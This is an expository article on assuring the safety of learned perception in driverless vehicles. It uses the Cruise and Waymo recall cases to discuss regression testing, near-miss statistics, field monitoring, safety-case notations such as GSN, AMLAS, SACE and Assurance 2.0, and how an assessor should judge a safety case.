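On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not keep track of her. The car then began to pull over, its standard response to a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

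Pulling over is usually sensible, and the design team had treated it as the safe choice. The car's perception failed after the impact, a phase that ordinary detection recall figures do not cover. Cruise employees had found the dragging in the car's recordings by the next morning. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise halted driverless service across the country. It then recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep a car stationary after certain collisions.

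Cruise estimated that without the change a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher of those rates, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one, so a longer trial was an unreliable way to find the fault. A hazard analysis covering what the car should do with a person underneath could have revealed it much sooner.

#### Waymo and stopped school buses

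Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and remain stopped. Waymo's software also had a feature to prevent its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature conflicted with the stopping rule only after a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove past the flashing lights. A test of whether the software could detect a school bus would have missed this problem.

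On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up what engineers later recognised as the first case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus. They traced the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so injury statistics could not have revealed the problem.

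Schools in Austin counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stay off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so.

Incidents continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Retraining the driving software would not have corrected this error, because a human made it.

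*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the offence, and school buses run less in summer. A count of correctly handled bus encounters would be better evidence.

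#### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The perception system had worked, but the car's response to the detection was wrong for faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles.

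Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the ODD, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding while engineers developed a permanent remedy. In June it also restricted freeway driving after it emerged that cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). An operator that owns every car can impose such limits in hours, but a manufacturer that sells its cars would need a way to disable the feature remotely, and should plan for this before the first sale.

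### What survives a change of weights

Retraining can repair one weakness and create another elsewhere, so the team has to decide which earlier evidence still applies. For a new version of the shuttle's detector with the same camera, purpose and network design, the team could reasonably divide the evidence as follows.

| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and division of the risk target | Still valid if the vehicle's function and ODD are unchanged |
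| Audit of the test labels | Still valid if no test images have entered the training data |
| Brake and camera hardware tests | Still valid if the new network runs as fast as the old one |
| Recall, robustness tests and formal proofs | Repeat |
| Correlation between the camera's and the lidar's misses | Measure again |
| Runtime monitor settings | Check again, especially if the monitor reads the detector's internal data |
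| Validation of the simulator | Partly valid, but the new network may fail in different scenes |
| Miles driven without a hazardous failure | Background evidence only, unless the team can show that the relevant behaviour is unchanged |

The team can repeat many of these tests quickly by replaying recordings, but it cannot replace the road mileage so cheaply.

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must assess whether an update affects a type-approved function and document the result. If the update does affect one, the manufacturer must seek an extension or a new approval from the approval authority. The manufacturer also uses an identification number to link the approved functions to the software that performs them. This process works well for annual releases, but a company that retrains every two weeks would either spend most of its time seeking approvals or be tempted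 to describe its changes as minor. In the United States, Waymo could install its school bus correction without prior approval, which was faster but meant that the outside check came only after installation.

#### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version still handles situations that the old one handled. The test suite should include every known field failure, and the pass criterion has to cover the whole episode. The August release would have passed a school bus test that ended when the car stopped, but the car had to stay stopped until the bus retracted its arm.

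Teams often add field failures to the training data, so they should hold back some similar scenes for testing. If the shuttle misses a woman with a pram at dusk, the developers can train on images of her and test on other people with prams on other evenings. They should also set limits for each group of people before seeing the results.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a small part of the fleet, monitors it, and expands or withdraws it depending on the results. Waymo released its school bus correction in increments over 12 days.

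Releasing an update in stages limits the number of people exposed to a bad release, but it often fails to reveal a rare fault before the release expands to more cars. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a new fault appears on average once every 500,000 miles. If 5% of the cars have the new version, they drive 200,000 miles in a week, and the fault has only a 33% chance of appearing. If the whole fleet had the update, the fault would appear about eight times a week. The season also matters, because a release tested in July would encounter very few school buses.

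### Estimating crashes from near misses

Because crashes are rare, researchers try to estimate how likely they are from near misses. They can do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

For each encounter, the team records the shortest time to collision, meaning the time left before impact if nobody changed speed or direction. It keeps the cases below a threshold, here 1.5 seconds, and calculates how far each fell below it. A collision corresponds to a shortfall of 1.5 seconds. For a high enough threshold, the chance that a near miss has a shortfall greater than y approximately follows the generalised Pareto formula

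P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape, determines how quickly extreme cases die out. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose the shuttle fleet records 500 such near misses in a million kilometres and σ is 0.25 seconds. The estimated number of collisions depends heavily on the shape.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Collisions per million km |
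|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 9,500 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 110 | 4.5 |

With 500 near misses, the 95% interval for the shape parameter extends about 0.09 either way, which is nearly the whole range in the table. The fitted scale partly compensates, but the uncertainty is still large. The method can give an estimate long before the team has enough collisions to count. The team should always publish the interval with that estimate.

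Learned perception causes a more serious problem because it can violate the formula's assumption that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. The assumption may hold when the shuttle detects people a little late. But if the shuttle never detects someone, it doesn't brake at all, and a set of late but successful stops contains no information about how often this happens. The near-miss log may also omit these cases, because the shuttle cannot calculate a time to collision for a person it has not detected. Engineers should analyse late and missed detections separately, and measure distances with a sensor that the detector does not use.

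### Which signals to monitor

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require developers to look for new risks in the field, and UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators. None of them specifies which signals a perception team must record or the thresholds at which it must act. A manufacturer that logs only collisions could therefore comply, as could one that checks thousands of detections a day.

For the shuttle, a useful set would include:

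- how far away the detector first reports each pedestrian, compared with the stopping distance
- people whom the lidar finds and the camera misses
- changes of label while the vehicle is tracking one object, which would have exposed the problem in Tempe
- remote assistants' answers, which other staff later check against the video
- complaints, citations and recordings from outside the company

The last of these can reveal what the vehicle's own sensors and software missed. Austin's school buses, for example, had cameras on their stop arms. For each signal, the team should decide in advance what would trigger an investigation, a restriction of the ODD or a return to the previous version.

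Regulators would need far less detail to compare companies, but they don't have even that. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal crash data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to state whether software or a person was in control just before impact. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions.

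## Building the safety case and judging someone else's

The shuttle team now has a risk target, audited data, test results, a backup for the detector and a monitoring plan. It still has to explain which claim each document supports and why the claims together are enough.

### Writing the argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety argument as a diagram. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy is how a goal is split into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom of the diagram. Contexts, assumptions and justifications sit beside the goals and strategies they affect. A black square marks a point that needs a further argument, such as why the list of hazards should be trusted.

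The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has fewer elements. The author connects each claim to its evidence with an argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Both notations can express the same case, but GSN makes assumptions easier to see, while CAE puts more pressure on the author to justify each step.

The table below gives a short GSN argument for the shuttle's detector, using the invented pedestrian budget and test results from earlier.

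| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The shuttle dangerously fails to detect a pedestrian at most once per 100 million km |
| Context | One town-centre route, up to 20 km/h, one fixed version of the network |
| Assumption 1 | The shuttle meets a pedestrian in a critical position at most once per 1,000 km |
| Goal 2 | The detector fails in at most 1 of 100,000 critical encounters |
| Strategy | Go from encounters to frames: a failure means missing the person in all three decisive frames |
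| Assumption 2 | Misses in successive frames are independent |
| Assumption 3 | The shuttle stops in time if the detector finds the person in any of the three frames |
| Goal 3 | Recall is at least 97.8% per frame for the people on this route |
| Justification | 0.022³ is about 1 in 100,000 |
| Solution | 39,800 of 40,000 test frames correct; 98.2% at the cautious end, after the larger label audit and scene checks |

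The arithmetic is right and the test result is better than the requirement, but the argument fails at Assumption 2, because a detector that misses a person in one frame will often miss them in the next.

The team could repair the argument by adding a lidar. A detector cannot miss a person in all three frames more often than it misses them in one, so the test supports the weaker claim that the camera misses at most 1 person in 50, without assuming independence. The lidar must then miss at most 1 in 2,000 of the people the camera misses, since 1/50 × 1/2,000 is 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 people whom the camera missed and the lidar found. If the camera really misses 1 person in 200, finding them in ordinary driving would take 1.2 million encounters, four times as many as a direct test of both sensors together. The repair is worthwhile only if the team can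 collect camera misses deliberately and show that they resemble those on the route.

### AMLAS for the detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for building this kind of argument. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a template the team fills in to make one part of the argument.

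| AMLAS stage | Work on the detector | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which vehicle safety requirements the detector must meet | Requirements independent of any technology |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable limits | Performance and robustness requirements, with a record of their validation |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check images | Development, internal test and verification datasets; a log of how the team made them |
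| 4. Learning | Train candidates and choose one | The network, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on data its developers have not used | Verification results and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | Install it on the vehicle's computer and test it there | Log of assumptions, integration test results |

The guidance illustrates the early stages with a pedestrian example. At 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The resulting requirements include locating pedestrians within 5 pixels and recognising whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

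The accuracy requirement shows how badly this translation can go wrong. If 95% of frames contain nobody, a detector that never reports a person is right in 95% of frames and meets the requirement. The guidance warns against relying on a single measure, and an assessor should insist on separate limits for missed people and false reports.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to be difficult, with more fog, glare and half-hidden objects than a vehicle would usually meet on the road. Such data help find failures, but the raw miss rate will be too high to use as an estimate for the road without reweighting. Paterson and colleagues also give a good reason for the last stage, which is that the vehicle's computer may need a compressed network with less precise weights. The team therefore has to repeat the verification on that hardware.

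In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Markus Borg and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. They describe AMLAS as producing 34 pieces of safety evidence. Their system runs in a simulator with a deliberately narrow ODD, so the study shows that a team can complete the process, but not that the result predicts safety on real roads.

AMLAS assumes the vehicle's engineers have already given the detector the right requirements. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, so it suits an end-to-end driving model less well. Paterson and colleagues still list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

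### SACE for the shuttle on its route

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the system around the component. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

| SACE stage | Main outputs for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | What the shuttle can do by itself, a model of its surroundings, and operating scenarios |
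| 2. Hazardous scenarios | A validated list, based on the shuttle's interactions and decisions |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules and limits that keep those scenarios safe, such as a lower speed beside parked cars |
| 4. Safety requirements | Validated requirements for the shuttle and its subsystems |
| 5. Design | A reviewed design at each level of detail |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Possible failures introduced by the design, and measures against them |
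| 7. Operation outside the context | Proof that the shuttle recognises the boundary, and a strategy for minimising risk beyond it |
| 8. Verification | A test strategy, justified tests and their results |

The SACE argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits that claim into operation inside and outside the defined context. This split is useful because a team can easily forget about operation outside the context. If fog thickens beyond the permitted limit halfway along the route, for example, the shuttle has left its ODD with passengers still on board.

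The AMLAS argument for the detector fits underneath the SACE argument for the shuttle. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and does not cover safety work after deployment. Neither method supplies enough mathematics to get from the vehicle's risk target to a limit on single frames. Salay and colleagues designed their division of the risk target as a separate GSN module to fill that gap.

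### How Waymo writes and uses its safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach to building a safety case, which covers the whole driverless ride service, including remote and roadside assistance. Each method that Waymo uses to judge readiness has its own acceptance criterion and its own branch of the argument. The two main subclaims in each branch are that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the service meets it.

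The writers use tables instead of diagrams. The tables list each argument and its evidence, with one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments. For example, one method compares Waymo's software with a model of an attentive driver in conflicts that other road users start. One of its listed limitations is that it doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts. The writers have to use the counter-arguments column to name alternative approaches and explain why they rejected them.

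Safety experts who did not develop or run the methods write the case. The methods' owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting a test team write about its own test. However, a case can give reasons for rejecting alternative methods and still omit evidence against its claim. For example, a writer could explain at length why Waymo chose one driver model over another and leave out a group of pedestrians whom the software often detects late.

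*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that form the branches, including cybersecurity, traffic rules, predicted collisions, improper stops and interactions with vulnerable road users. A safety board approves the targets before each evaluation and later decides on the release. It can also approve a release with conditions, by capping the fleet's mileage, distributing it unevenly between cities or excluding dense fog from the ODD.

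Setting the targets in advance protects against moving them later. But the paper does not state them, and the board combines the twelve results by judgment. No criterion has formal priority, although single events have blocked releases. An outsider therefore cannot tell how far good results on other criteria could offset a poor result involving pedestrians. Waymo had already published these criteria when it released the August 2025 software that made cars drive past stopped school buses, so the review did not prevent a serious traffic violation.

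### Assurance 2.0 and unresolved objections

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who argued that testing alone cannot assure AI, developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. Developers and reviewers search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or its support, and record them in the case. The team must then resolve each one by refuting it with evidence, changing the system or the argument, or showing that the remaining doubt is too small to matter.

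In the shuttle's argument, "the same coat hides the person in every frame" is a defeater for Assumption 2. Under Assurance 2.0, Goal 2 has no valid support until the team has dealt with this defeater, and only mentioning it under limitations is not enough.

Salay and colleagues explain that Rushby also wants the steps between claims to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Uncertain generalisation, such as from test images to the road, then occurs only where evidence directly supports the lowest claims. A reviewer can see where the case relies on judgment, but the writer has to add claims to close every gap, which makes the case longer.

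The team should stop work on the safety case only when it is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can fully justify that confidence for learned perception, because some triggering conditions remain unknown. Assurance 2.0 still has a practical advantage over a column of notes, because a reviewer who raises a good objection can hold up the approval.

### The audit of Waymo's programme

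Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had completed independent audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, after several months of work. Waymo described itself as the first company in autonomous driving to complete both. According to EVMagz, the auditors found that Waymo complied with ISO 15026-2, a general standard on assurance cases, and with a best practice for assessing safety cases from the developers' consortium AVSC.

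An outside check of this kind is worth having, particularly in a country where no federal official has to perform one, but it covers less than the word "safety" may suggest. ISO 15026-2 covers the structure and contents of an assurance case and sets no limit on injuries or undetected pedestrians. An audit of a programme can establish that the company writes and reviews its case in an orderly way. Each new software release still needs its own evidence, and in the same month Waymo was correcting how its software responds to school buses.

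### A procedure for the assessor

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues) recommends starting with how well the evidence supports each claim and working upwards. That is sound for checking details, but an assessor with limited time should begin with the questions whose answers could make the details irrelevant.

1. **What exactly is up for approval?** The answer should name the vehicle, the software version, the ODD and the place. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British government, would not let a company test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then operate in Milton Keynes.
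2. **Who chose the risk target, and when?** Ask for the dated approval and the reasons.
3. **Can the team follow one hazard from the vehicle to a test result?** The assessor should pick the hazard, such as a child stepping out at dusk, because the team will have rehearsed its own example.
4. **Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false?** Change each one by a plausible amount and recalculate. In the shuttle's argument, this exposes Assumption 2 within minutes.
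5. **Where did the data come from?** Check dates, locations and labeling instructions, and have someone label a random sample again.
6. **Does the result survive its own uncertainty?** Ask for the cautious value, for separate results by group and lighting, and for the inputs behind any adjusted recall figure.
7. **What did the team find that counts against the claim?** Compare the case with the raw test logs, the list of software faults and any incidents on the road.
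8. **What would make the company stop the service?** The monitoring plan should name the signal, the threshold and the person with authority to act.

The assessor can then approve the vehicle, refuse it, or approve a narrower use than the company asked for, such as daytime service only. A refusal should name the step that failed, so the team knows whether it needs more data or a different design.

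Some weaknesses are visible before the assessor has checked any calculation.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The target has a later date than the result | A detector exactly at the limit passes one test at 95% confidence 5% of the time, but at least one of ten independent tests 40% of the time | The original target and a list of every test the team ran |
| Test and training images come from the same drives | The detector may only be recognising scenes from its training | Results on new recordings that the assessor has chosen |
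| The team multiplies failure rates without showing independence | A shared cause in 1% of failures can dominate the total | Joint tests of the sensors, and the total with 1% shared |
| The case contains no failed tests or known limits | Every detector fails somewhere, so the team did not look or left the failures out | Rejected versions, fault reports and dissenting reviews |
| The lowest claims are too vague to be false | No test result could contradict them | A measurement that would disprove each claim |

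Salay and colleagues found the last problem in a published framework from Aurora, a self-driving truck company. One of the framework's most detailed claims is that "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". An assessor could not test that claim as it stands, although the framework is a template and a finished case may be more specific.

### Objections to safety cases

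Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues concede that her criticism of GSN's tree structure may also apply to Waymo's tables, and they offer the extra columns and separate authors as a remedy. These help, but employees still fill in the columns. An assessor is better protected from this bias by reading the raw test logs, because the safety case's writers did not select their contents.

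It is also hard to show that safety cases make anything safer. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and the rules at the same time, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate. In one notorious failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption about its vehicles.

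Defenders of safety cases can reply that the alternatives have no better record for learned perception. HORIBA MIRA advised against a prescriptive approval test because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method existed. Those reasons justify using safety cases now, but they do not show that safety cases work. Researchers could partly test that in a small study by planting known errors in copies of a case and counting how many of the errors assessors find.

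Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect their designs and recordings, and a regulator can read confidential material that the public cannot. But those reasons hardly apply to the risk target, the list of assumptions or the results for children and wheelchair users. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks, which will be difficult while companies keep their own benchmarks secret.

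Many authorities also lack staff who understand machine learning. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) records an older form of this complaint, that a safety case's value depends on the regulatory culture around it. A generalist can ask for the date of a target or notice that the case contains no failures, but judging whether synthetic rain is realistic takes a specialist. An authority that cannot hire one should pay for an outside expert who does not work for the applicant.

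### What official guidance offers so far

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) puts the text of the UN rules in a table beside explanations and examples. It covers safety cases, simulation credibility, safety management, monitoring and confirmatory tests. An assessor can already use the draft to check whether a manufacturer has understood each requirement.

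HORIBA MIRA's proposals go further on machine learning. The manufacturer would give the assessor a safety case report on the vehicle, and the operator would give one on the route. Each would be a summary short enough to examine. The manufacturer would also set numerical requirements for detection, position and speed, and have the training and test data audited for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Testers should record a failure if the vehicle does not detect a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian never steps into its path. Dangerous misses are much easier to find this way than by counting collisions.

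The British report, which does not necessarily represent government policy, rejects a universal numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Policy-makers would have to decide whether the statistical confidence is high enough. Chinese assessors will have uniform test scenarios to use alongside the manufacturer's file.
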